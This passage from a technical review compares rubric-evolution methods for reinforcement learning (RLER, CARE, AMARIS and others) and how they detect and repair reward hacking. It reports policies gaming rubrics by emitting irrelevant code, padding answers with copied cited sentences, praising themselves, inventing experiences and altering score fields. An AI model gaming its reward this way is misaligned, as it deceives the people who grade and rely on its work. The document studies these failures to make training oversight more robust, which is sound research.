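| Fault: contains irrelevant program code | 0 of 8 | 0 | Deleted |

The invented result is by far the most serious item in the table, but the criterion that guards against it ranks sixth because the fault is rare. The ranking also understates how strongly this criterion affects the faulty rollout, whose mark is 0.875 away from the group's average. On the evenly split criterion, every rollout is 0.5 away. Half marks can change the order. If four surveys had full marks for their summary and the other four had half marks, the standard deviation for the summary criterion would be 0.25, and the criterion against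 invented results would rank above it.

The rule deletes the guard against program code because the guard's standard deviation is now zero. But it may be zero because the guard worked, if an earlier version of the policy often included code and the penalty stopped it.

Eight clean rollouts don't even show that the habit has gone. The chance that a guard has a standard deviation of zero depends on how often the policy still shows the fault:

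| Share of the policy's responses with the fault | Chance that all eight rollouts are alike |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 50% | 1% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 99% | 92% |

If a policy still commits a fault in one response out of twenty, the rule will delete the guard against it on about two visits out of three. The problem is worse in the bottom rows, where 99% of responses contain the exploit. All eight rollouts usually contain it, so the rule deletes the guard even though the guard has completely failed to prevent the exploit.

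Deleting a guard that gives every response the same mark doesn't affect the current update, but it can do harm when the prompt comes up again. Suppose the exploit returns in one of eight responses. If the guard were still in place, the judge would check for the exploit automatically. Without the guard, the rubric writer has to identify the exploit again among eight long responses, include it among at most five proposals, and word the new guard well. If it succeeds, the new guard takes effect at once. Otherwise, the update may reinforce the exploit, and the next chance to add a guard for that prompt comes about 276 steps later.

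Each guard also applies to only one prompt, but the same policy is trained on all of them. A behavior the policy learns on one prompt can spread to thousands of others, and the rubric writer has to discover it separately on each one.

An exploit that a penalty had suppressed could return once the penalty is removed, because the permanent criteria may still reward it. Experiments are needed to test whether exploits do come and go in this way over a long run.

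Something similar happened in DR Tulu's training, though to one of the extra rewards rather than a pruned criterion. At step 650 the team switched off the reward for citations, because it seemed to have converged and its many calls to outside services slowed training badly. In a test from the same checkpoint, they trained one copy with the reward and one without until step 1,300. The copy without it did slightly better, averaging 61.2 over four benchmarks against 60.6. But citation performance dropped later in the main run, and the team restored the reward from step 3,350 to step 4,000.

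### Keeping guards permanently

The obvious remedy is to move a guard into the permanent set once it has caught an exploit, or to exempt guards from pruning. The judge would then check for the fault on every visit. The guard would not change the advantages while no rollout showed the fault, but it would affect them again as soon as one did.

Adding guards requires more judge calls. If each visit to a prompt added one permanent guard, the fourteenth visit would need 112 extra calls, nearly doubling the 120 in the earlier example. In most of those extra calls, the judge would find nothing wrong.

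The judge's mistakes also add up. Suppose it wrongly reports an absent fault 2% of the time, and its errors are independent. With one guard, there is a 15% chance that at least one of the eight rollouts wrongly loses marks. With 14 guards, the chance is 90%. A badly conceived guard would be worse, because without pruning, which might eventually have removed it, it would keep penalizing good answers for the rest of training.

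Keeping retired guards in a list and having the judge test a few at random on each visit would take less computation. Any guard that caught something would return to the active set. Some guards don't need a language model, since a short program can find a block of code or a sudden change of alphabet. With one list for all prompts, an exploit discovered on one prompt could also be checked for on the rest. All of these variants still require deciding which guards to keep permanently, and standard deviation doesn't help with that decision.

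### The exploits that appeared in training

A deliberately small experiment shows most clearly that a negative criterion can suppress a habit. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, without search tools, on a single prompt asking for a survey paper on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents before it answers. The only initial criterion was that the response mention the first paper to propose the technique. One run used only this criterion throughout, and another used evolving criteria.

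Some responses contained Python code instead of a survey. One loaded a file of survey responses that the prompt never mentioned, calculated how similar the texts were, and ended with the claim that the code "creates a survey". In the run with evolving criteria, the rubric writer added a penalty for irrelevant code, and code then became less common than in the run with the fixed criterion.

This is evidence that the loop can find an unforeseen fault and reduce it, but the case was an easy one. Code is conspicuous, so the rubric writer and the judge could hardly miss it. The single prompt also came up at every step instead of every 276 steps, which gave the guard far more opportunities to act. And the code may not have been an exploit in the strict sense, because the initial criterion, which is about one early paper, neither rewards nor discourages it. Shao and colleagues describe it as a known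 quirk of Qwen models. The experiment doesn't show how well a guard works against a fault that earns marks elsewhere in the reward.

Citations give an example of such a fault. DR Tulu's citation reward splits an answer into claims and has a language model check each one against the passage it cites. A sentence copied word for word from its source is perfectly supported, so copying is a safe way to score well. Padding an answer with copied sentences also raises the score, because the reward averages over claims. Suppose an answer has ten claims that need support, only four have it, and all its citations point to real passages. Its citation reward is 0.64 by the paper's formula. If the policy appends ten copied sentences with correct citations, the reward rises to 0.82, although the six unsupported claims remain.

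Shao and colleagues give copying retrieved text and adding irrelevant cited statements to a long answer as examples of behaviours that negative criteria are meant to discourage. *DR Tulu*, a blog post from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which released the model, adds the overuse of citations without synthesis. These descriptions don't include counts of how often each fault occurred before and after a negative criterion was introduced.

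A penalty for copying is also hard for the judge to apply. The rubric writer reads the search results and can recognize a copied passage, but the judge receives only the question, the final answer and one criterion, so it can't compare the answer with its sources. It would have to infer copying from signs such as abrupt changes of style. Padding is easier to penalize because irrelevant statements are visible in the answer itself.

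### How much of the improvement comes from revision

DR Tulu-8B did well on benchmarks, but revising the rubric was only one of several changes in its training. Before reinforcement learning, the model learned from about 16,000 worked examples, most of them generated by GPT-5. The permanent criteria drew on search results, and extra rewards encouraged searching and citation.

Search is what made the criteria specific. Shao and colleagues had a search-equipped model, GPT-4o-search-preview, sort criteria into those that state a particular fact and those that only name a topic. "The response should mention benchmarks A and B" is of the specific kind, while "should discuss benchmarks" is not. The same model then checked the stated facts:

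| Source of the criteria | Share that state a specific fact | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One general rubric for all prompts | 0 | – |
| Language model without search | 0.22 | 0.94 |
| Search results, before training | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| Rollouts and their search results, during training | 0.52 | 1.00 |

Criteria written during training were no more specific than those written from search results beforehand. Their perfect accuracy is encouraging after the false remark in the limewater example. But the checking model ignored claims it found no evidence for or against, so perfect accuracy means only that it found no false claims.

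The training comparisons tell a similar story. For 500 steps, the researchers trained an intermediate version of the model on each of three static rubrics. Starting from a different intermediate version, they then ran 650 steps with and without evolving criteria. The first edition of the paper gives these scores on four benchmarks. ScholarQA-CS2 and ResearchQA test the synthesis of scientific literature, HealthBench uses medical questions, and DeepResearchBench covers general topics:

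| Training | ScholarQA-CS2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model for the 500-step runs | 73.4 | 37.5 | 69.6 | 39.4 | 55.0 |
| General rubric | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 34.1 | 53.9 |
| Criteria written without search | 83.2 | 34.8 | 65.0 | 37.6 | 55.2 |
| Criteria written from search results | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 | 56.7 |
| Starting model for the 650-step runs | 76.1 | 34.3 | 67.8 | 38.5 | 54.2 |
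| Criteria written from search results | 83.2 | 39.3 | 67.8 | 39.0 | 57.3 |
| Search results plus evolving criteria | 84.9 | 38.9 | 68.7 | 40.2 | 58.2 |

Writing the static criteria from search results raised the average score by 1.5 points compared with writing them without search, and adding evolving criteria raised it by another 0.9. The general rubric seems to have done harm in this edition. The revised edition still describes a decline in its text, but its averages are 54.7 before training and 54.8 after, effectively a tie.

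Every rubric, including the general one, raised the ScholarQA-CS2 score by at least seven points, while scores on the other three benchmarks mostly stayed level or fell in the 500-step runs. Half of the ScholarQA-CS2 score depends on citations, and the citation reward was on throughout these runs, so it probably accounts for much of the shared gain. The test that switched the reward off began only at step 650, when the policy had already learned to cite, so it can't show how much the reward contributed before then.

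A difference of 0.9 is also small compared with the noise in such tests. When the researchers ran GPT-4.1 twice on the same 900 HealthBench questions, its scores differed by 17.1 points, apparently averaged over individual answers. Differences of that size would typically move the overall average by about 0.7 points between runs, and any variation in training would add to that. ScholarQA-CS2 and DeepResearchBench, which show the largest gains from evolving criteria, have only 100 questions each.

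A later comparison in the 2026 revision makes a real effect more plausible, because the advantage of evolving criteria over static ones grew during training, reaching up to 2 points. The gap would widen if static criteria gradually stopped separating the policy's answers, but also if evolving criteria were closing exploits, and benchmark averages can't distinguish the two explanations. These averages are still a better guide than the training reward, which did not reliably predict benchmark scores in this project.

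Reinforcement learning as a whole improved scores far more than evolving the rubrics did. Ai2's model card, *DR Tulu 8B*, gives scores that average 54.5 before this stage and 65.6 after it, a gain of about 11 points. On ScholarQA-CS2 the gain was 16 points, about 11 of which came from the two citation scores. Readers who take DR Tulu's benchmark results as evidence for evolving rubrics therefore give the revision too much credit, since most of the improvement came from other sources.

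The method doesn't seem to need a much stronger model to write and apply the criteria. In another run for the revised paper, Qwen3-8B, the model the policy started from, both wrote the rubrics and judged the responses. The policy gained 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 when the GPT-4.1 models did both. Revision alone added no more than about 2 points in the direct comparison, so most of each gain must again come from the rest of the training. The run shows that an 8-billion-parameter model can supply a useful rubric reward, but it provides little evidence of how well such a model spots exploits.

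## Detecting an exploited criterion and repairing it

RLER and the previous-step version of OnlineRubrics compare responses from nearly the same policy, so they can hardly detect an exploit once nearly every response contains it. CARE (Contrastive Anchor-based Rubric Evolution), which Li and colleagues published in September 2026, is the most direct attempt so far to find and close exploits, because it compares the policy's highest-scoring rollout with a vetted answer from a stronger model and can change the rubric in response. Its rubric writer can reword a criterion that the policy has exploited, which neither earlier method allows.

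### The anchor and the two kinds of edit

Before training, GPT-4.1 is given each prompt with its rubric and writes an answer, called the anchor response. Li and colleagues generated 10,000 anchors and had Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 check them for unmet criteria, invented facts and unsafe content. Both models accepted 93.8% of them, and all 9,000 training prompts come from that group. People then checked 200 of the retained anchors and passed 199.

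During training, each prompt goes through these steps:

1. The policy writes 16 rollouts. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, marks them, and the reward is the share of criteria met, without weights.
2. The rubric writer, which is the same Qwen model, receives the top-scoring rollout, the anchor, and lists of the criteria that the rollout met and missed.
3. For each criterion the rollout met, the writer decides whether it did so in substance, as the anchor does, or through a loophole.
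4. If the writer finds an exploit, it rewrites the criterion or adds a prohibition against the behaviour.
5. If it finds none, it identifies the largest difference in quality between the two answers and turns this into a sharper or an additional criterion.

Li and colleagues call the repair in step 4 the Adaptive branch and the sharpening in step 5 the Chase branch. Each visit to a prompt leads to only one of the two.

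The instructions are meant to keep the writer from mistaking ordinary weakness for exploitation. An answer is not an exploit just because it is longer than the anchor, differs in style, or honestly fails some criteria. Every new criterion must be a yes-or-no question without vague words such as "appropriate" or "sufficient".

The writer must also keep every criterion it doesn't modify, so the rubric can grow but never shrink. Growth is slow because training passes over the data only about three times. If a revision takes effect the next time training reaches the prompt, as Li and colleagues describe, only about two revisions per prompt influence the policy. Their pseudocode instead applies the revised rubric to the current update.

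### What the edits look like

In the sports case from the first section, where the policy returned Python code, the anchor read like a broadcast, so the intended meaning of "script" was clear. The writer added a prohibition against anything other than a sports broadcast or announcement script, which does not penalize honest answers.

The mixed-language answer to the Arabic prompt led to a broader rule. The anchor was entirely in Arabic, and under the new prohibition the judge must accept only Arabic, without "unauthorized code-switching". A judge that applies this strictly could fail a good answer for giving a medicine's English name. Developers can also foresee language mixing without an anchor. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), for example, treats inconsistent language as a critical violation in its reward system.

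The third case illustrates sharpening. A user asked how music affects plant growth, and the rubric called for "detailed examples and specific studies". The policy discussed possible mechanisms without naming a study but still received credit. The anchor cited studies, so the writer changed the criterion to require at least two named studies or experiments.

This could equally count as an exploit, because the policy got credit for studies it never cited. The writer treated it as a gap in quality, so the new wording doesn't carry the severe penalty described below, which applies only to repairs. The new wording is also easy to satisfy dishonestly, since a model with 7 billion parameters can invent two studies. Checking them against the anchor would do little to expose them, because real studies could also be missing from it.

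Li and colleagues sort the repairs into 24 types by the behavior they address, such as placeholder text, repeated paragraphs and closing remarks that praise the assistant. In one example, the policy padded an answer about Tesla with cryptocurrency-scam language. Some of the behaviors look more like ordinary failures than exploits, such as returning plain text when the user wanted JSON, a structured data format. The list has no counts, so it doesn't show which exploits were common or whether any became rarer after a repair.

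### Why inspect the top-scoring rollout

Under GRPO, the top-scoring rollout has the largest advantage, so the update reinforces it most. If its score comes from an exploit, the exploit will become more common in later rollouts.

A more general argument comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*. They consider training that maximizes a reward $r$ while a penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the policy close to its starting point $\pi_0$. The best policy under this objective is

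$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If $\beta$ is 0.2, training multiplies the relative probability of a response that scores 0.9 by about 90, but that of a response that scores 0.1 by only 1.6. Scoring errors therefore affect what the policy learns mainly when they occur among the highest-scoring responses, because the trained policy rarely writes low-scoring ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by refining rubrics before training. GPT-4.1 compared pairs of answers from other models and added criteria that distinguished the two answers in each pair. The team then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on medical prompts and measured how often its answers beat those of Qwen3-8B. The win rate was 21.7% with the original rubric and 22.4% after refinement with one pair from a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Using one pair from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead gave 26.5%, and using four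 pairs from a varied set of strong models gave 34.4%. GPT-4.1 also judged which answers won, so the result shows improvement by the standards of the model that wrote the rubric.

With CARE, Li and colleagues refine the rubric during training instead. They did not compare CARE with rubrics that the same writer had refined once, before training, using the same anchors, so some of the gain could come from the anchors rather than from revising the rubric during training.

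Inspecting only the top-scoring rollout can miss exploits. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0, an exploit scores 0.9 and the group's average is 0.6. The writer reads only the honest answer, but the update still reinforces the exploit because it scored above average. CARE may catch the exploit in a later inspection, once it has become common enough to be the top-scoring rollout in a group.

Ties also make the choice of a top rollout arbitrary. In a rubric-training run in *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight responses to a prompt eventually got full marks in 41.2% of groups. If 16 rollouts tie and four contain an exploit, a random choice misses it three times out of four. The miss does no immediate harm, because the rubric gives no training signal in a tied group, but it wastes one of the few chances to revise that rubric.

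### The veto

Once the writer has added a prohibition, CARE has to make breaking it unprofitable. An ordinary average may not be enough, because an exploit can make up the lost mark elsewhere. CARE therefore uses a veto:

$$r_{\text{veto}}(y) = r(y)\prod_{k\in P} s_k(y)$$

Here $r(y)$ is the share of all criteria that response $y$ meets, $P$ is the set of criteria that carry a veto, and $s_k(y)$ is 1 if the judge finds that the response meets criterion $k$ and 0 if not. The product is zero if the judge finds that the response fails any criterion in $P$.

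Suppose a rubric has ten ordinary criteria and one prohibition. An exploit meets all ten but breaks the prohibition, while an honest answer meets eight and respects it:

| Response | Ordinary criteria met | Respects the prohibition | Average | With the veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 10 of 10 | No | 10/11 = 0.91 | 0 |
| Honest answer | 8 of 10 | Yes | 9/11 = 0.82 | 0.82 |

With averaging, the exploit still scores higher, even though the writer has identified it and the judge has marked it correctly. Giving the prohibition a weight above 2 would also reverse the order here, but a veto works no matter how many marks the exploit gains.

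The veto also applies to any criterion the writer rewrites, so a requirement that was worth one mark in ten becomes a condition for getting any marks, even for a response that fails it without exploiting the rubric.

A veto cannot help when every rollout breaks the rule, because all the rewards are then zero and so are the advantages. The anchor lets the writer recognize an exploit that the whole group shares, but the policy still has to produce a clean answer before GRPO can reinforce one. A single clean answer has a strong effect. If one rollout out of 16 is clean and earns any reward, its advantage is +3.87 and each of the others gets −0.26.

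### What a mistaken veto costs

The same severity makes errors expensive. In another invented example, all four rollouts respect the prohibition, and the best one meets every ordinary criterion. The judge then wrongly decides that the best answer has broken the prohibition. The table shows the advantages with correct marking and with the error:

| Rollout | Criteria actually met | Correct marking | Error, with averaging | Error, with the veto |
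|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best answer | 11 of 11 | +1.61 | +1.41 | −1.72 |
| Second answer | 9 of 11 | −0.23 | 0.00 | +0.66 |
| Third answer | 9 of 11 | −0.23 | 0.00 | +0.66 |
| Worst answer | 8 of 11 | −1.15 | −1.41 | +0.40 |

Under the veto, the update makes the best answer less likely and reinforces the worst, whereas under averaging it still favours the best. Even rare errors add up across rollouts and prohibitions, as they do with permanent guards in RLER.

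Judges make this kind of error more often on some tasks than on others. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three frontier models agreed with experts on 89–98% of the rubric items that the experts considered unmet, but on only 22–49% of those they considered met. A judge that strict would veto many good answers. However, such disagreements are less likely over a narrow rule against computer code than over an item that an answer can partly satisfy. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that undeserved rewards often harm reinforcement learning more than wrongly withheld ones. That favours strictness in general, but a mistaken veto withholds the entire reward rather than one mark.

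A badly written prohibition can also make its own flaws hard to detect. CARE inspects the top-scoring rollout, and a vetoed answer cannot be at the top unless the whole group scores zero. The writer therefore mostly sees answers that comply, and its instructions don't tell it to check whether existing prohibitions are fair. An easy safeguard would be to check the anchor against each new prohibition and reject any prohibition it violates, but Li and colleagues describe no such test.

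*MetaRubric* (2026) describes a stricter procedure that accepts a rewritten criterion only if the new wording brings scores on held-out responses closer to those of a reference panel. A separate review must also confirm that the original requirement is intact. These checks address the risk that a writer who works from the policy's responses will adapt the rubric to what the policy already does.

Other experiments give qualified support to strict rewards. *AdvancedIF* (2025), which Li and colleagues cite as a precedent, trained Llama 4 Maverick with a reward of 1 for meeting every criterion and 0 otherwise. The model scored 58.1 on the paper's own benchmark, against 53.6 with partial credit. However, the benchmark also counts only responses that meet every criterion, and training with partial credit did better on instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation.

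A veto can also cancel only part of the reward. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, each group of medical criteria has a failure clause that cancels that group's credit. Removing these clauses lowered the score on physician-written criteria from 36.8 to 34.5, a small difference given the variation between runs. When the researchers put all the criteria into one all-or-nothing group, all rollouts received the same reward in about two thirds of the rollout groups, so those groups gave no training signal.

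CARE also gives a mark for respecting each prohibition, so in the ten-criterion example an empty answer could earn 1/11, more than a full answer that the judge vetoes. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) avoids this problem when training image generators. Its veto cancels a positive reward when a detector finds a known exploit, but avoiding the exploit earns nothing, so the model can't gain reward just by avoiding it.

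### How reliable are the detections?

Since a false alarm can create a harmful prohibition, Li and colleagues audited the repair branch's decisions. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 reviewed all of them, and human annotators reviewed 200. The researchers then repeated the audit with a rubric writer that had no anchor:

| Audit result | With anchor | Without anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Both models agree with the detection | 95.2% | 65.3% |
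| The models disagree with each other | 0.5% | 17.1% |
| Both models reject the detection | 4.3% | 17.6% |
| Human agreement | 99.1% | 67.1% |

The anchor prevents false alarms by letting the writer check how a sound answer meets the same criterion. Without an anchor, the writer has to decide from its own knowledge whether an answer is suspicious, and both auditing models reject more than one in six of its detections.

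However, the audit covers only the exploits that the writer reported. Suppose the policy's top rollouts contain 100 exploits and the writer reports 20, all correctly. Agreement would be 100%, but 80 exploits would go unrepaired. To measure how many exploits the writer missed, auditors would have to examine rollouts that the writer had judged clean.

A detector can have high precision and still miss many exploits. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) tested whether language models could recognize reward hacking in programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms but missed many cases. When models judged one sample at a time, even the best, GPT-5.2, detected only 45% of the hacks, and the researchers concluded that comparing samples works better. This conclusion supports CARE's use of comparison, but the missed cases also show why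 agreement on reported cases is weak evidence of how many exploits remain.

CARE's writer is also limited by being the same model as the judge. To identify an exploit, it has to reverse a score that it gave earlier. The anchor provides new evidence, but the model may make the same error when writing as it did when judging.

### Benchmark results

Li and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models for three passes over the data. Arena-Hard-2.0 is a later version of Arena-Hard, and its style-controlled score corrects for length and formatting. InfoBench measures the share of detailed requirements that a model meets. The FollowBench score here is the share of responses that satisfy every constraint in the prompt.

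The ablations, in which the researchers removed one part of CARE at a time, all used Qwen2.5-7B-Base:

| Training | Arena-Hard-2.0 | Arena-Hard-2.0, style-controlled | InfoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.5 | 1.9 | 74.8 | 38.8 |
| Imitation of the anchors | 1.3 | 2.6 | 82.2 | 61.7 |
| Static rubric | 2.0 | 1.9 | 81.2 | 62.8 |
| Static rubric + two general criteria | 2.4 | 2.1 | 82.0 | 64.9 |
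| OnlineRubrics | 3.2 | 1.5 | 79.0 | 61.1 |
| CARE, repair only | 5.3 | 9.3 | 82.9 | 64.4 |
| CARE, repair only, no veto | 3.4 | 5.1 | 80.8 | 63.4 |
| CARE, repair only, no anchor | 4.4 | 5.7 | 77.4 | 59.3 |
| CARE, sharpening only | 9.3 | 10.2 | 81.1 | 65.2 |
| CARE, complete | 10.7 | 11.8 | 83.9 | 68.5 |

Removing the anchor lowered the InfoBench score by 5.5 points and left the policy worse than one trained with a static rubric on both InfoBench and FollowBench. Revision can therefore do harm when the writer misidentifies exploits. Removing the veto also lowered every score, by up to 4.2 points, which suggests that the veto helped more than its mistakes hurt in this run.

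Repair alone adds less than the complete method's results might suggest. On InfoBench and FollowBench, it performs about as well as a static rubric with two general criteria against hacking, which need no online revision. It clearly beats that rubric only on Arena-Hard-2.0, where sharpening alone gains more. Most of CARE's gain on that test therefore seems to come from demanding better answers rather than from closing exploits. The complete method, which combines repair and sharpening, still does best on all four measures, and it is the only one that keeps improving its win rate against the anchors throughout the 300 steps.

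The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct follow a similar pattern:

| Training | Arena-Hard-2.0 | Arena-Hard-2.0, style-controlled | InfoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.5 | 3.2 | 78.1 | 71.4 |
| Imitation of the anchors | 1.7 | 2.7 | 83.1 | 72.2 |
| Static rubric | 5.3 | 3.9 | 83.3 | 75.6 |
| Static rubric + two general criteria | 6.0 | 4.2 | 84.6 | 76.3 |
| OnlineRubrics | 6.8 | 4.3 | 80.4 | 73.1 |
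| CARE | 10.8 | 12.2 | 86.7 | 78.4 |

CARE still leads on Arena-Hard-2.0 after the correction for style, so longer or more heavily formatted answers are unlikely to explain its lead. CARE also beat a static rubric on every reported measure with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. But the benchmark comparisons have no error margins, and none includes RLER.

Li and colleagues highlight FollowBench's style constraints, on which CARE raised the base model's score from 48.0 to 94.7. The static rubric had already reached 91.0, so little of the increase came from revising the rubric.

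In both tables, OnlineRubrics did worse than a static rubric on InfoBench and FollowBench, which conflicts with Rezaei and colleagues' reported results. But the tables come from a rival group's reimplementation, which used a different judge and unweighted rubrics written by a language model instead of weighted ones written by people.

The choice of benchmarks may also matter. InfoBench and FollowBench test explicit requirements, and adding several criteria about general quality makes each explicit requirement a smaller part of the reward. On the standard version of Arena-Hard-2.0, which rewards better answers overall, OnlineRubrics did beat the static rubric for both models. The comparison shows that the method's gains don't carry over to every setting, but it doesn't overturn the original results.

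CARE slows training by increasing the average step time for the base model by 41%, from 318 seconds with a static rubric to 449 seconds on 16 A100 GPUs. Over 300 steps, that adds almost 11 hours to a run of about 27 hours. CARE makes one comparison per prompt regardless of the number of rollouts, whereas OnlineRubrics makes eight. Developers also have to prepare the anchors, but only once. Li and colleagues suggest running the comparison only occasionally, or only on prompts where an exploit seems likely.

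### What if the anchor is wrong, or the policy outgrows it?

CARE needs a reliable starting rubric and at least one valid reference answer, or anchor, for every prompt. These requirements are reasonable for everyday instructions, which GPT-4.1 can usually answer well, but harder to meet in specialist research, where the anchor might contain the same error as the policy's answer and make it look normal. GPT-4.1 also writes each anchor to fit the original rubric, so the anchor may lack the quality that the rubric omits.

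Screening removes some bad anchors, but it also selects prompts on which two frontier models agree. Training leaves out the 6.2% of candidates that at least one model rejected, which may include the prompts where a good reference is hardest to write.

An anchor could also limit a policy that becomes better than the model that wrote the anchor. Li and colleagues reply that the anchor is a reference point and not a ceiling. The instructions tell the rubric writer that either the policy's answer or the anchor may be better, so a new criterion can reward something the policy does well and the anchor lacks. But the instructions also call the anchor the "Golden Response", which may bias the writer towards it.

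Their experiments support part of this reply. CARE did better than direct imitation of the anchors on every measure in both tables, so it does more than teach the policy to copy GPT-4.1. With CARE, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also scored slightly higher than GPT-4 on the harder part of InfoBench, but GPT-4 is older than the model that wrote the anchors. In the main run, the trained base model won only 47% of comparisons with the anchors. CARE therefore still has to be tested on a policy that is clearly better than its anchors.

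## Revising from the record of past training

CARE's rubric writer works from the current rubric and one pair of answers. It has no record of earlier edits or how the policy responded to them, so it could repeat a fix that has already failed. Researchers can avoid this by studying a finished training run and changing the rubric before the next one. They can also store evidence during a run for the rubric writer to use.

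### Repairs between training runs

The announcement in the four-rollout example resembles a habit that emerged in real training at the Chinese company Ant Group. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained the 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3-30B-A3B using a bank of more than 10,000 rubrics. They trained it in stages, first on instructions that are easy to check and then on creative and emotional writing. In the early stages, the policy quickly learned to exploit particular criteria, and the reward rose in spikes that made further training pointless.

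To find the cause, the researchers collected rollouts with unusually high rewards and sorted the recurring tricks into types. They then added a defence to all later stages. A language model checks the first sentence of each response for praise of the user's question, such as "This is a great question," and the whole text for praise of the response itself, such as a note that it is well structured. A response with either fault scores zero, whatever else it contains. In the four-rollout example, this would change the announcement's advantage from +1.51 to −1.67 and raise the best honest answer's advantage from +0.30 to +1.00.

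The check applies to every prompt, so nobody has to rediscover the habit on each one. But it defines both faults by their wording, which leaves gaps. It misses praise of the question that comes in the second sentence. It might also miss a plain claim to have covered everything, because the instructions list notes, bold labels, and phrases like "this response is" followed by praise.

Huang and colleagues report that training became markedly more stable and could continue for longer. They don't report how common self-praise was before and after the change, or compare otherwise identical runs with and without the check. The final model averaged 70.5 on seven benchmarks of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction following, against 65.3 for the starting model, but that gain reflects the whole training programme.

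Such a review also catches only what the reviewers consider a fault. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the model when it has felt most alive. The untrained model replies that it has no personal experiences, while the trained model describes a solo trek through the Swiss Alps. The researchers present this as a success for a rubric that rewards human-like writing, but another developer might consider the invented memory an exploit.

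Other published accounts are more about the grading system than the rubric. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes models in four test scenarios that learned to exploit the evaluation system during ordinary reinforcement learning, for example by altering a score field instead of doing the task. Protecting the score field would prevent that, but rewording a criterion wouldn't. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that more capable models hack rewards in more sophisticated ways, but that evidence is mixed on whether they do so more often. Of these accounts, only Huang and colleagues' describes a company changing its rubric after finding an exploit in training. The accounts don't establish whether the largest AI developers do the same.

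### How AMARIS keeps a record

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AMARIS*, automate this kind of review and carry it out during training. Each step goes as follows:

1. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, marks each rollout against the current rubric. The reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets.
2. The same model writes a diagnosis of each rollout. It looks for signs of reward hacking, considers whether the rubric encouraged them, and suggests what the policy should learn next. Its input includes a reference answer where one exists, the size of the policy and the current step number.
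3. GPT-5.1 condenses the diagnoses into a summary of the step, which names the main exploit and the weakest criterion.
4. GPT-5.1 then consults a database of earlier diagnoses, summaries and edits. It always receives the last four summaries, and it writes about ten search queries to find older material on similar problems.
5. Using all this, GPT-5.1 revises the rubric and stores a record of the edits, the reasons for them and the history it consulted.

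In symbols, the update is

$$(G_{t+1}, u_t) = U(G_t, b_t, I_t)$$

where $G_t$ is the rubric at step $t$, $b_t$ the summary of that step, $I_t$ the history retrieved from the database, and $u_t$ the new record. Without $I_t$, the revision would depend only on the current rubric and the current rollouts. The revision runs in the background, so the judge may still be using the previous version of the rubric.

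The updater chooses among three kinds of update. A defensive update discourages a fault, a curriculum update raises the standard once the policy has mastered the existing criteria, and a maintenance update keeps the rubric largely as it is. The updater can create, rewrite, delete, reweight, merge or split criteria, but it may not change a few permanent ones, such as a requirement that the final answer be correct.

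In a defensive update, the updater checks the retrieved history for the same fault. If an earlier penalty didn't stop the fault, the updater can give that penalty more weight. The rubric writer in OnlineRubrics has no such record, so it could choose the same inadequate weight every time.

A stronger penalty helps only if the earlier one was too small. If the judge didn't detect the exploit, a higher weight doesn't affect the responses it missed, and it further lowers the reward for any honest response that the judge wrongly marks down.

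The extra analysis uses about 2.7 million tokens per step, or more than a billion over a 400-step run. Diagnosing individual rollouts accounts for 86% of those tokens.

### One rubric for all prompts or one for each

AMARIS can maintain one global rubric or a separate rubric for each prompt. The global rubric starts from the first batch of rollouts, and the updater can revise it at every step. A revision based on one prompt then applies to all the others, which RLER's separate active sets don't allow. But a global rubric can't list the particular facts each answer should contain.

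A per-prompt rubric starts from the criteria supplied with the dataset, and the updater can revise it only when the prompt comes up again. In a 400-step run with batches of 256 prompts and a dataset of 20,000 prompts, each prompt would come up about five times, roughly 80 steps apart. Each prompt also has its own database, so the updater can't look up an exploit it has diagnosed on another prompt.

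The paper's formal definition of recent summaries covers the previous four training steps, not the previous four visits to a prompt. Taken literally, this would usually leave a per-prompt rubric with no recent summaries, because the gaps between visits are long.

### What memory adds to the results

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for up to 400 GRPO steps in each of four fields: science, medicine, instruction following and creative writing. The table compares AMARIS with the best score that any rival method achieved on each benchmark, and with versions of AMARIS that have only part of the memory:

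| Training | GPQA-Diamond | HealthBench | IFEval | InfoBench | IFBench | WritingBench | Creative Writing v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 35.0 | 22.7 | 77.3 | 78.1 | 28.2 | 45.2 | 37.4 |
| Best rival method | 38.8 | 33.0 | 80.4 | 84.1 | 35.0 | 56.9 | 39.0 |
| Global rubric, memory switched off | 39.2 | 33.8 | 80.6 | 85.3 | 35.2 | 57.3 | 41.0 |
| Global, recent summaries only | 40.1 | 35.1 | 81.1 | 86.0 | 35.9 | 58.6 | 41.3 |
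| Global, search only | 39.8 | 35.3 | 81.0 | 86.2 | 36.0 | 58.2 | 41.4 |
| Global, both | 41.1 | 35.6 | 81.5 | 86.6 | 36.4 | 60.4 | 41.7 |
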